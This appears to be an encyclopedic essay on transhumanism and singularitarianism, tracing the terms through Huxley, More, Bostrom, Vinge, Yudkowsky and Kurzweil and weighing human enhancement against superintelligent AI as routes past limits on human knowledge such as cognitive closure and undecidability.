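# Transhumanism and Singularitarianism: Human Enhancement or Superintelligent AI as the Route to a Leap in Knowledge

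## What transhumanists and singularitarians believe

Transhumanism and singularitarianism are overlapping movements whose members hope that technology will produce minds greater than any living human mind. If there are truths that humans today can't discover, the question is whether we should improve ourselves to find them or build something else that can.

Neither movement stands neatly for one of those answers. Transhumanists have long counted artificial intelligence among their interests, and singularitarianism's founding text includes improved human brains among the ways to reach its goal. Both words have also changed in meaning over the years, one of them considerably.

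### Transhumanism

The biologist Julian Huxley titled a short chapter of his 1957 book *New Bottles for New Wine* "Transhumanism". He used the word to mean "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Only scattered individuals had done this so far, and he wanted the whole species to do it. Huxley did not build a philosophy on the word. The philosopher Max More says in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that the modern movement coined it independently and found Huxley's chapter years later. More's 1990 essay introduced it as the name of a philosophy. He defined it to include any philosophy of life that seeks to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form and limits through science and technology, guided by life-promoting values.

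Huxley thought humans would remain human, but More expects people who apply technology to themselves boldly enough to become beings who are no longer human, which he calls posthuman. He edited the magazine of the Extropy Institute, which he describes as the first explicitly transhumanist organisation. The institute used "extropy" as a metaphor for a system's intelligence, order and drive to improve. The first singularitarians also came from among its members, the Extropians.

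The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the movement's aims more systematically in *Transhumanist Values* (2005). He holds that the ways of living, feeling and thinking open to human organisms are a tiny part of what physics allows, and that some of the rest may be extremely valuable. The central transhumanist value, for him, is having the chance to explore these possibilities by using technology to enhance human beings. This requires that technology keep advancing and that humanity avoid any catastrophe that would destroy it or permanently cripple its potential. Ideally, everyone should have access to the results. Individuals should choose which enhancements they want, if any. Bostrom does not think transhumanists have to be optimists, since he accepts that the same technologies could cause human extinction.

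Knowledge is only one of the goods on this list, along with longer lives, better moods and sharper senses. But Bostrom conjectures that human brains "may cap our ability to discover philosophical and scientific truths", and that philosophers may have failed to settle their oldest questions because they are not clever enough. His remedies include education, public debate, memory-enhancing drugs and artificial intelligence. He thinks AI could contribute enormously to the search for knowledge once it matched or passed human ability. A leading statement of transhumanist values therefore already includes both human enhancement and AI as routes to knowledge, and Bostrom sees no conflict between them.

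### The Singularity and superintelligence

Singularitarians take their name from the "singularity". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann used the word for a point that technological progress was approaching, past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word a narrower sense in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, but he himself considered the arrival of minds greater than human ones essential. He argued that progress driven by such minds will be much faster and will include making still greater minds, an idea he credited to the statistician I. J. Good. He said he would be surprised if such minds arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

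Vinge listed four ways it might happen:

- computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks, together with the people who use them, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity;
- the link between a person and a computer might become so close that we could fairly call the user superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

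Of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence, only the awakened computer leaves people out. Someone closely linked to a machine is still a human being, and so is someone whose intellect has been improved by biology, so at least two of the routes involve people. The network is a third if its users count as part of it, as Vinge suggested. He called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification (IA), in contrast to AI, and thought it was very likely the easier route. In the best Singularity he could imagine, humans would become their own successors.

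Superintelligence is the usual name for a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, whatever it is made of. An enhanced person would qualify, and so would a computer program or a copy of someone's brain running on a computer, if it were good enough. Equating superintelligence with AI therefore assumes that AI is the route that will succeed.

Vinge also distinguished weak superhumanity from strong. A weakly superhuman mind is like ours but runs faster. He asked readers to consider how long they could be kept locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Strong superhumanity would involve more than speed. Vinge admitted that he could not say exactly what, but he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would arrive at a single human insight in a thousand years of dog life.

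The distinction between weak and strong superintelligence matters more for knowledge than the choice of material. A weak superintelligence would reach in a week what humans might have reached in centuries, but only a strong one could discover what humans never would, however much time they had. The example of the dog makes it easy to believe that minds can differ in this way. It leaves open whether anything could stand to us as we stand to dogs, because humans have language, writing and mathematics to build on, and dogs don't.

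### Four meanings of "singularitarian"

Mark Plus, an Extropian writer, coined "singularitarian" in 1991. Two early definitions identified singularitarians by their opinions. In a glossary posted to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) gave Plus's meaning as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". The other definition, which Yudkowsky quoted elsewhere, was a person who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity in human history.

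Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and he wanted a movement to go with it. By his own account, quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry on the term, he asked Plus for ownership of the word "singularitarian", received it, and defined it "to involve activism". *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a kind of manifesto dated 1 January 2000, defines singularitarians as partisans of the Singularity, people who think it desirable to create a greater-than-human intelligence by technology and who work for it.

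Yudkowsky named four principles as matters of definition and treated the others as descriptions of what most singularitarians think. The principle he called Singularity allows a wide range of beliefs about the event. A singularitarian might expect faster economic growth that ends hunger, or a planet rebuilt as computers with everyone living inside them. Yudkowsky thought this difference should hardly affect what either person did next. Activism requires a singularitarian to act, and he graded it by degree. He put someone who helps when a chance comes along at 25 per cent, someone who looks for chances at 50 per cent, and someone who does full-scale planning at 80 per cent.

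Under Ultratechnology, the Singularity has to be a natural event that people cause by technical means, not a matter of prophecy or destiny. Yudkowsky concluded from this that greater-than-human intelligence must involve a change of hardware, so a brilliant new philosophy of life does not count, however much wiser it makes its followers. Finally, Globalism requires a singularitarian to seek the Singularity for all of humanity. Yudkowsky gives the example of a woman who believes that the first person to copy her mind into a computer will gain everything and leave the rest of humanity behind, and who intends to be that person. She is working towards a Singularity, but she is not a singularitarian by his definition.

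Yudkowsky's deepest motive, which he gave under the descriptive principle called Intelligence, was about knowledge. He judged that nearly everyone in history, including his younger selves, would have got the great questions wrong because they lacked arguments nobody had yet thought of. He saw no reason to think his present self was different, and believed there was at least one argument, as deep as any he knew, that he had not found. He called this the ultimate reason he was a singularitarian. The reasoning resembles Bostrom's remark about philosophers, though Yudkowsky puts much more weight on it.

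The meaning of "singularitarian" then broadened again. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word for anyone who understands the Singularity and has "reflected on its implications" for their own life. Such a person need not do anything about it. Kurzweil also redefined the Singularity as a future period, beginning around 2045, in which technological change becomes so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Greater minds play a large part in his picture, since he expects people to merge with their machines, but he defines the event by the speed of change. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, an entry in that online forum's reference pages, records still looser uses, the loosest covering anyone who predicts that a Singularity will happen. It adds that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps in jest, that followers of his original sense call themselves "Elder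 Singularitarians".

Michael Anissimov, who worked at the Singularity Institute, wanted instead to keep the term for people who advocate creating superintelligence. In a passage that the technology blog Futurismic quoted in *The three schools of Singularitarianism*, he argued that superintelligence would transform the world whether technology in general is speeding up or slowing down. He said a technology matters only for whether it helps to create superintelligence and whether that superintelligence is friendly, and he called the rest "just decoration."

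The same confusion arose between institutions. *The Singularity Wars*, a short history written from inside the community, describes how Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found in 2008, taught about promising new technologies, while the Singularity Institute worried about runaway machine intelligence. The two had little in common except the word "Singularity". The Institute eventually sold the name and its annual conference to the University and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On his website, Yudkowsky now advises readers to "forget the word", and he regards everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier, including the *Principles*, as obsolete.

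The strict sense is still the useful one for questions about knowledge. A greater mind is at least the kind of thing that could find what lesser minds have missed, while faster gadgets might leave people no better able to understand the universe than before.

### Where the two views differ

Transhumanists believe that human beings should be free to use technology to improve themselves beyond their present limits. Singularitarians believe that people ought to create a greater-than-human mind, and to do it well. Neither view follows from the other. Max More insists that transhumanism itself includes no particular means or schedule, and he reports that transhumanists disagree about whether a sudden jump is coming. Some expect one when superintelligence arrives, while others expect different technologies to advance at different rates, with slow periods as well as fast ones.

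A person can therefore hold both views, as the British futurist David Wood does. He writes in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* that he calls himself a singularitarian on his business card, and Transpolitica's *Endnotes* to his work on the Singularity lists another of his books, subtitled *The Case for Active Transhumanism*.

Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, calls himself a transhumanist but not a singularitarian. He wants human beings to turn themselves into superintelligences. But in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian* (2016), he takes the Singularity to mean a range of futures with accelerating technological change, some of them terrible, and he thinks it would be immoral to advocate it as such. The disagreement is partly about vocabulary, because Cannon is objecting to something close to Kurzweil's Singularity. By Yudkowsky's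 definition, a person who works to create superintelligent humans for everyone's benefit might well be a singularitarian.

Singularitarians who are not transhumanists are harder to find. Yudkowsky assumed they existed, since one passage of the *Principles* addresses readers who had come directly to singularitarianism "without stopping off at transhumanism along the way". The position is coherent, because someone might want a machine to cure diseases and prove theorems while preferring that people stay as they are. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, rejected both views. In a widely read *Wired* article in 2000, he argued that humanity should give up research into the most dangerous of these technologies, including advanced robotics and genetic engineering.

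In *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, the sociologist James Hughes (2013) reported a survey of the audience of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank sympathetic to transhumanism. Almost half of the respondents supported both views to some extent, a quarter supported transhumanism alone, and a third supported neither. These groups include nearly everyone who answered, so very few can have supported singularitarianism alone. About a third of the transhumanists in this friendly audience either rejected singularitarianism or were indifferent to it. Readers of the think tank's website are not a representative sample of the public, or even of AI researchers, so the survey is weak evidence of how common each view is.

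Hughes also found that the respondents disagreed about what they were supporting. Only 52 per cent of the singularitarians expected new technologies to cause an abrupt, cataclysmic change across the world by 2050, as did 31 per cent of the other respondents. According to Hughes, some singularitarians consider every other project, including human enhancement, pointless compared with a quick and good Singularity, while many transhumanists dismiss the Singularity as a religious hope expressed in technical terms. The science journalist John Horgan had made the same charge in 2008. Yudkowsky tried to exclude such hopes from the definition of singularitarianism with his principle of Ultratechnology, but a definition cannot show that the singularitarians' forecast is sound. Hughes was not neutral, since he wanted democratic governments to manage rapid technological change and thought that faith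 in a sudden rupture distracted people from politics.

Transhumanists and singularitarians each disagree among themselves about which route to greater intelligence is likely to work, which is safer and which should come first, so "transhumanism versus singularitarianism" is a misleading name for the dispute. Yudkowsky wrote that the intellectual heritage of singularitarianism came from transhumanism and Extropianism. Among his examples of technologies that could produce a greater mind, he named artificial intelligence, "neurocomputing interfaces" and neurohacking, his term for biological ways of raising intelligence. His 2001 glossary lists genetic engineering, extra brain tissue and surgery under neurohacking. He strongly favoured AI, but as the best route to a goal that others might reach through the brain.

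### The charge that it is all one movement

Some critics think the movements differ less than this distinction between routes suggests. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group transhumanism and singularitarianism with five other movements under the acronym TESCREAL. The other five are Extropianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe), rationalism (here the community around the forum LessWrong), effective altruism (the attempt to do the most good with given resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions). In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, they argued that the seven belong together because they share members, funders and origins in twentieth-century eugenics. They said these movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that the race does harm now for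 the sake of an imaginary utopia.

Much of the genealogy is sound. Singularitarianism grew out of Extropianism, as its own founder said, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom influenced several of the later movements. Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society shortly after he published his chapter on transhumanism. Torres finds another link in the idea of existential risk, telling R. U. Sirius in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?* that it was first defined as anything that might prevent the creation of a posthuman civilisation. That is looser than Bostrom's definition, which refers to the destruction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or of its potential. A person could dread that without wanting to become posthuman. But Bostrom goes on to explain that such a catastrophe matters to transhumanists because it would prevent a posthuman future, so Torres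 has a point about the idea's ties to transhumanism.

Defenders answer that movements with shared origins need not share a programme. In 2023, a decade after publishing his survey, Hughes replied to the TESCREAL charge in an essay with Eli Sennesh. They compared the charge to a conspiracy theory and complained that it omitted left-wing futurists. The survey partly supports them, since its respondents split in ways that people who supported all seven movements as a package would not. On eugenics, transhumanists reply that they want the opposite of what the eugenicists did. Bostrom cites the eugenics movement as a reason to distrust central plans for improving people and to leave the choice to individuals.

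Gebru and Torres do not accept that individual choice removes the problem. The disagreement is about what was wrong with eugenics. If the wrong was coercion, a voluntary programme open to everyone avoids it. If it was ranking people by ability and hoping for more of those ranked higher, any proposal to raise human intelligence shares the fault, even if people take it up freely. This objection applies less clearly to someone who wants a machine to do the thinking and would leave human beings as they are.

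## What limits human knowledge

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent predicted that progress would end. In his essay on the Singularity, Vinge notes that Stent allowed for one exception, since the development of a transhuman intelligence would be enough to prove the forecast wrong. Vinge thought that if computers never developed such intelligence, people would get a future much like the one Stent predicted, a golden age of powerful machines that nobody knew how to improve further.

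Whether a more capable mind could restart progress depends on what stopped it. There may be too much for one person to study, or too little time to think it through. Perhaps nobody has made the observation that would settle the question. Some kinds of mathematical problems have no general method of solution, for humans or any other mind. Human brains may also be unable to form the ideas that some answers require. A mind that overcame one of these limits might do no better than ours against another.

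### More knowledge than one person can learn

Scientists have to learn what earlier scientists found before they can add to it. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the "burden of knowledge" in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008). Everyone is born knowing almost nothing and learns at a limited rate. As the stock of knowledge grows, inventors can study for longer, which leaves them less time for inventing, or they can learn a narrower part of it, which leaves them dependent on colleagues. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and worked on its architecture with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They were joined by Federico Faggin, who was probably the only person in the world who did.

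Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it increased in all 36 technological fields he examined. He found the ages of about 55,000 inventors through a public website and calculated that the age at first invention was rising by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became less likely to change fields between patents, which he takes as a sign of narrower expertise. The inventors whose ages he could find were not a random sample, so the age result is less secure than the other two.

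Jones found that fields with more accumulated knowledge had larger teams and narrower specialists, but their inventors did not start any later than in other fields. He attributes this to career choice. Few people would enter a field that demanded ten extra years of study unless it paid better, and competition evens out pay across fields. Inventors in all fields therefore study for about the same time, so where there is more to learn, each inventor learns a smaller share of the field.

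Research also seems to yield less for the same effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2017) measured research productivity by dividing a rate of growth by the number of researchers needed to produce it. The density of transistors on computer chips kept doubling about every two years, but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms sampled. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold.

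The 41-fold fall is less serious than it sounds, because it is a fall in growth divided by effort. A 23-fold rise in effort lowers that ratio 23-fold even if growth stays the same, so slower growth accounts only for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Bloom and colleagues also count an idea as a constant percentage improvement, so chipmakers must add twice as many transistors with each doubling as with the last to be credited with the same number of ideas. They admit that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

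Other economists have drawn nearly the opposite conclusion by counting ideas differently. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents for a given amount of research had risen, but that the firms' growth, after accounting for their patenting, had declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), a review of the field, mentions the possibility that new technologies have become less disruptive while research has remained as efficient. Neither patents nor growth comes close to measuring how many truths about the world have been discovered, since a firm can patent something trivial and a profound discovery may do nothing for growth.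 The evidence that inventors know a smaller part of their subject is stronger than the evidence that there is less left to discover.

Economists call that second possibility "fishing out", meaning that people make the easy discoveries first and the remaining ones are harder. Jones shows that fishing out and the burden of knowledge would have similar effects on growth, but they would matter differently to a greater mind. A mind that could learn everything would be free of the burden of knowledge, but would still have only the harder discoveries left to make.

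The growth of knowledge may burden philosophers most. In *Transhumanism and Philosophy* (2014), Torres, who years later became one of transhumanism's leading critics, recalls Wilfrid Sellars's view that philosophers try to understand how things in general hang together. Nobody can now know enough to do this. Humanity's knowledge has grown enormously while individual memory has not, so each of us is ignorant of a larger share of what is known than our ancestors were. Torres thought that a mind with a vast memory could solve this problem of "size" without having any new kinds of thought.

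The physicist David Deutsch thinks the volume of knowledge is less of an obstacle than it looks, because a good theory reduces what people have to learn. Nobody could memorise every recorded observation of the planets, he writes in *The Fabric of Reality*, but many astronomers understand the planets' motions as fully as anyone does, because one theory, Einstein's general relativity, covers them all. Jones's inventors, however, were working in ever larger teams and narrower specialities, so in technology at least, unifying theories do not seem to have kept up with the accumulation of detail.

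### Speed and evidence

A mind that ran faster than ours could read and think more in the same time. Vinge compared this advantage to the one people have over natural selection. Evolution tests a design by letting animals live or die, while people can imagine what would happen, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected superhuman minds to outpace us in the same way.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists several reasons why computers are well placed to have this advantage. Language models can already take in several books in seconds. Engineers can copy a system together with everything it has learned, and the copies can share their experience. The report reserves "superintelligence" for a system that would reliably outperform, on virtually any subject, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on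 one problem for ten years. A weak superintelligence, in Vinge's sense of a mind like ours that runs faster, might meet even this standard. It would need to do the work of an even larger group of experts, but it would not need to have thoughts they couldn't understand.

Thinking is only part of research. A very fast mind might take an afternoon to design a drug that delays dementia by ten years, but someone would still have to give it to people and wait to see who became ill. Genewein and colleagues point out that experiments on organisms, economies and the weather take place in real time unless researchers can simulate them precisely enough, which requires much of the knowledge the experiments were meant to supply. Instruments also take time to build. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected them in 2015, with detectors several kilometres long. Some evidence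 no longer exists. A superintelligence is unlikely to find out what a shepherd said five thousand years ago if nobody wrote it down.

Even a perfect reasoner would need evidence. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, an imaginary agent that marks the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and adjusts the weights after each observation. No computer could carry out the full calculation. Averaged over all computable worlds, this method makes the fewest possible prediction errors. Yet AIXI does not know at first which of those worlds it is in, and has to act and observe to find out. A greater mind could choose better experiments than ours and learn more from each, but it would still need to do some.

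### Questions that no reasoner can settle

Some limits on human knowledge would remain even with perfect evidence and unlimited time. The clearest example is the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will finish or run forever.

A sceptic could then write a second program called Contrary. Given the text of any program, Contrary uses the checker to predict whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, running for ever if the prediction is "finish" and finishing if the prediction is "run for ever". If the sceptic gives Contrary its own text, the checker predicts whether Contrary will finish, and Contrary does the opposite. The checker's prediction is therefore wrong, so no checker can always be right.

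The proof applies to every mind whose reasoning a computer could reproduce, however large or fast. But it shows only that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. An ingenious person can often work out that a particular program will finish, and a greater mind could do so for many programs that we can't work out, just as AI systems have recently settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades.

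A problem can also be solvable in principle but not in practice. For example, with any known method, finding the shortest route through some long lists of cities would take a computer longer than the universe has existed. Genewein and colleagues add that such limits usually describe the worst case, and that approximate answers are often good enough.

### Questions that human minds may be unable to answer

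Vinge's speeded-up dog faces a different kind of barrier, one that more time would not remove. Torres gives quarks, palindromes and the stock market as examples of things a dog could never think about, because it lacks the necessary concepts. Philosophers call this condition cognitive closure, and some believe humans are subject to it too.

In *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), the philosopher Colin McGinn distinguishes problems, which a given creature can in principle solve, from mysteries, which it cannot. A mystery need not be about anything strange. McGinn remarks that a steam engine would not become magical in a world where nobody was intelligent enough to understand it. Whether a question is a mystery depends on the creature, so another species might easily solve our mysteries yet be unable to solve problems we find easy.

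McGinn then argues that we should expect some mysteries. Human minds evolved, as bodies did, and evolved things are good at some tasks and bad at others. People cannot fly unaided, see ultraviolet light or hold ten thousand items in short-term memory. He sees no reason why our ability to form theories should be the one faculty without such gaps.

To show what closure would be like from the inside, he imagines intelligent beings who cannot form the idea of a gap within an object. They understand the space between two rocks, but they can only think of each rock as solid throughout. They notice that rocks can be split and that other things can be squeezed, and they wonder how. In his example, the answer is that objects consist of atoms with empty space between them, which these beings cannot conceive. The question would look to them like a deep philosophical puzzle, though we can see that it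 is elementary physics and that they are missing a concept.

McGinn suspects that we are in the same position with consciousness, the self, meaning, free will and knowledge. His evidence is the way philosophers have failed. Some explain consciousness away as something simpler, some declare it a brute fact, some appeal to the supernatural, and some deny that it exists. Each answer is unsatisfying enough to drive people to another, and philosophers have cycled through them for centuries. McGinn thinks we should expect this if we cannot think of the true answer.

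McGinn also guesses that our limits come from the way we understand things, which is by seeing how simple parts combine, according to rules, into larger wholes. This works for geometry, grammar and most of physics. It does not seem to work for consciousness, because we cannot see how any arrangement of nerve impulses would add up to a pain. McGinn asks readers to take his hypothesis seriously rather than believe it, and he admits that he has no theory of human reason remotely comparable to what linguists know about grammar.

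Other philosophers have shared his pessimism without drawing the same conclusion. In *The Future of Philosophy is CYBORG* (2020), Torres quotes Thomas Nagel, who thought that philosophers must keep seeking the truth even though they will reach it only to a very limited extent, and that lowering the aim until success is assured would be wishful thinking. Bertrand Russell wrote in 1912 that the human intellect would never settle some of the most profound questions "unless its powers become of a quite different order". Unlike transhumanists, Russell was not proposing to change those powers. His "unless" is the starting point for inflationism, the proposal to improve philosophers instead of lowering the aims of philosophy.

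Torres also distinguishes questions that we can ask but not answer from questions that we cannot even ask. McGinn's beings, for example, can ask how a rock splits, but a dog has no question about quarks. A long record of failure may be a sign that we cannot answer a question, but there can be no such record for a question that nobody is able to ask. McGinn's evidence therefore bears only on the questions we already have. The case for unaskable questions rests on comparing ourselves with animals.

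Even among the questions we can ask, those we are bad at answering may still be answerable. McGinn compares the mind to a Swiss army knife, with separate tools for separate jobs. The philosopher Diana Pérez argues that his argument from this picture to closure is inconclusive, and McGinn concedes part of the point. A mind badly suited to a task may still manage it with another of its tools, as an adult might laboriously work out an alien language that no child could pick up. If philosophy is like that, progress will be slow but may still be possible.

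Vlerick and Boudry (2017) make a different objection in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. They think McGinn confuses two senses of "understanding", representing the right answer and grasping it psychologically. Nobody can picture a space of ten dimensions, but mathematicians prove theorems about such spaces. Perhaps scientists could write down a correct theory of consciousness that never felt like an explanation to anyone. McGinn would then be wrong about what we could discover, even though consciousness would still baffle us, as he says.

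The table pairs each barrier with the kind of superintelligence that could remove it. "Weak" superintelligence here includes a larger memory as well as greater speed, as it does in Torres's usage.

| Barrier | What could remove it | What would still be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Too much to learn | Weak superintelligence | Discoveries that are hard even for someone who knows everything already known |
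| Too little time to think | Weak superintelligence | Experiments and building work that take place in real time |
| Missing evidence | No amount of intelligence alone, though either kind could choose better experiments | Waiting for results, and facts that left no trace |
| Undecidable questions | Neither kind | Finding a method for every case, although either kind might settle more single cases |
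| Cognitive closure | Strong superintelligence | Any concepts that the stronger mind lacks in its turn |

### Deutsch's reply: humans are universal explainers

Deutsch holds that humans can in principle understand anything that any mind can understand. If so, strong superintelligence is impossible, and the greatest mind anyone could build would only discover sooner what people would eventually have discovered.

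In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that the brain is a universal computer, meaning that it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. In his view, human hardware can therefore differ from that of aliens or AIs only in speed and memory, and we can increase both. If somebody builds a machine that thinks faster than the brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

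The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* quotes the remark, which Deutsch rejects. He told Patel that if aliens had special hardware for concepts we lack, it could only be another computer. Engineers could therefore make a device that calculated the same signals and passed them to a human brain, giving the wearer those concepts too.

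Patel objected that humans do not seem equally capable even of ordinary tasks. More than a fifth of American adults, he said, cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, such people lack certain ideas or the wish to acquire them, much as someone who says he would like to speak Mandarin may never want it enough to learn. Patel then asked why identical twins raised in different families have such similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that an unmeasured cause might be responsible, perhaps the way adults treat a small child, but he could not name one that anybody had found. This answer is weak, but he may not need it, because people could differ in speed and memory from birth and still all be able to understand the same things, given enough time.

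Deutsch has a better reply to claims that a problem is insoluble. Anyone can say that an unsolved problem lies beyond human understanding, but the claim explains nothing about the problem. Turing's proof is different because it gives a reason why no general method could exist. Deutsch also doesn't think that undecidability would stop us from understanding nature. If a law of physics contained an uncomputable function, physicists could still write it into their equations and study its properties. They would be unable to make some predictions, as already happens for many other reasons.

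Deutsch and McGinn contradict each other less than they seem to. Deutsch's argument about hardware concerns people with devices added to their brains, while McGinn is writing about people as they are. If a philosopher needed an implant to form the concept that explains consciousness, Deutsch, McGinn and Russell could all claim to have been right. Deutsch told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a human intellect. It follows that an ape without those changes is, in McGinn's terms, closed to what humans know.

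They disagree about whether unaltered humans, with paper, computers and unlimited time, could arrive at every explanation. The universality of computers does not settle this, because a universal computer can run any program it is given but could not necessarily have written it. A laptop, for example, can check a proof that it would never have found. People have to think up their own explanations, and Deutsch's claim that they can think up any explanation is a further claim about human creativity. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* adds that people cannot wipe and reload their brains, and that limited memory restricts the theories they can entertain. Notes and computers ease this restriction, but someone who has to look up every step of a theory may never see how it all fits together.

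Deutsch also assumes that a computer could reproduce whatever the brain does. Most scientists would agree, but Genewein and colleagues mention Roger Penrose's proposal that consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate.

In his later essay *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn directly denies that the intellect is "a universal machine". He argues that evolution has limited resources and does not produce abilities that animals can do without. He concedes that humans know a great deal they never needed for survival, and he calls this knowledge a by-product of useful faculties. This concession weakens his argument, because quantum mechanics was no more useful to our ancestors than a theory of consciousness would have been, and people discovered it anyway. We therefore cannot use evolution's limited resources to predict which knowledge is beyond us.

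McGinn knew that to prove his case he would need a theory of human reason that implies certain ideas are out of reach, just as a theory of grammar shows which languages a child could not acquire naturally. Nobody has such a theory, so the record of failure in philosophy may only mean that the problems are very hard.

Deutsch would have to show that human guesswork and criticism can reach every explanation. He concedes that no experiment could refute his view. In an interview with Philosophy Now (2000), he predicted that people will one day understand consciousness as well as they now understand life, which was once just as mysterious. If unaltered humans found and understood a theory of consciousness, McGinn would be wrong about the problem he uses as a model for all the others. This would still not prove that humans can explain everything, because answering any number of questions cannot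 show that there are none we are unable to ask.

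## The case for enhancing human thinkers

McGinn was pessimistic about human minds as evolution left them. Transhumanists can accept his pessimism, but they argue that if people aren't intelligent enough to solve the deepest problems, people should become more intelligent.

### Inflationism

Mark Walker (2002), in *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy*, proposed keeping philosophy's traditional aims and enhancing philosophers to pursue them. He called this inflationism and gave it the slogan "philosophy ought to abandon us". Philosophers from Plato to Hegel hoped for a complete and final account of reality, but Walker thought it would be surprising if the human mind were equal to that task if it is a product of natural selection. Donald Davidson denied any mismatch between the aim and our abilities. Pragmatists such as Richard Rorty gave philosophy more modest aims, which Walker called deflationism,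 and Thomas Nagel kept the old aims while expecting to fall short of them.

His argument can be set out like this:

1. Philosophers want the whole truth about reality.
2. Human beings as they are now are probably not intelligent enough to find it.
3. When an aim is beyond our abilities, we can lower the aim or raise the abilities.
4. The aim is worth keeping.
5. Technology may soon allow us to create thinkers far more intelligent than we are.
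6. Therefore we should consider creating such thinkers, who could do philosophy better than we can.

In his conclusion, Walker leaves open whether creating these thinkers would be ethical, and he concedes that inflationism fails if nobody can create them.

Walker tried to make the fifth premise testable. An ape with a human-sized body would have a brain of about 400 cubic centimetres, an australopithecine about 600, and a modern human has about 1,300. Walker proposed engineering a primate with 2,200, which he nicknamed *Homo bigheadus*. He hypothesised that it would exceed us in intelligence by the same margin as we exceed chimpanzees, and could think about parts of reality that we cannot. Biologists had already enlarged the brains of frog embryos by inserting RNA from a single gene, and he suggested that they try doubling the size of a rat's brain. He admitted that a larger brain might need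 a stronger heart and skeleton and a longer life to mature, and that the brain's organisation might matter more than its size. There is also no scale for comparing intelligence across species. We can say that an orang-utan is more intelligent than a Great Dane, but not by how much, so nobody could test whether *Homo bigheadus* was ahead of us "by the same margin".

Torres argued for enhancement with a story about Ted, who wants to move a one-ton boulder and spends years lifting weights. He becomes extremely muscular but still can't move it, because no human body could. If he had spent those years building a crane that he could wear like an exoskeleton, he could have moved the boulder by pulling a lever. Torres compared Ted to philosophers and the boulder to their problems. He concluded that most philosophers would do more good by helping to bring about mind-expanding technologies than by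 working on questions that the best thinkers in history have failed to answer.

An earlier article, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Philosophy* (2011), also discusses inflationism, arguing that two constraints built into human minds have held philosophy back and that technology could in principle remove both. It appeared under the name Philippe Verdoux, but Torres lists it among their own publications, so the two names represent one supporter of inflationism. Torres also used the name Verdoux for *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* (2009), which argues that there could be a moral duty to pursue enhancement even if historical progress is an illusion and the future looks bleak.

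### Should philosophers accept their limits?

McGinn drew the opposite lesson from the same pessimism. He guessed that philosophers would be just as perplexed in a million years, and Torres quotes his advice to "simply acquiesce in our constitutional limitations". Philosophers could still work on lesser goals, such as analysing concepts, ethics and politics. The philosopher Simon Critchley gave similar advice in the *New York Times*, comparing philosophy to scratching an itch without being able to cure it. Messerly (2015) replied in *Future Technology and Philosophy* that more intelligent people might be able to cure the itch.

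McGinn's advice to accept our mental limits makes sense if those limits are fixed, but people who could change them would need another reason to accept them. Walker makes this point against the deflationists, who had argued that philosophers cannot achieve their traditional aims. If technology removed the obstacle, the deflationists would have to argue that philosophers should not achieve them. Walker finds some support in Hilary Putnam, who called for a moratorium on the grandest questions of metaphysics but declined to guess what another millennium, or another Renaissance, might make possible. Walker thinks a change in our biology as large as the one separating us from australopithecines would matter at least as much as a Renaissance.

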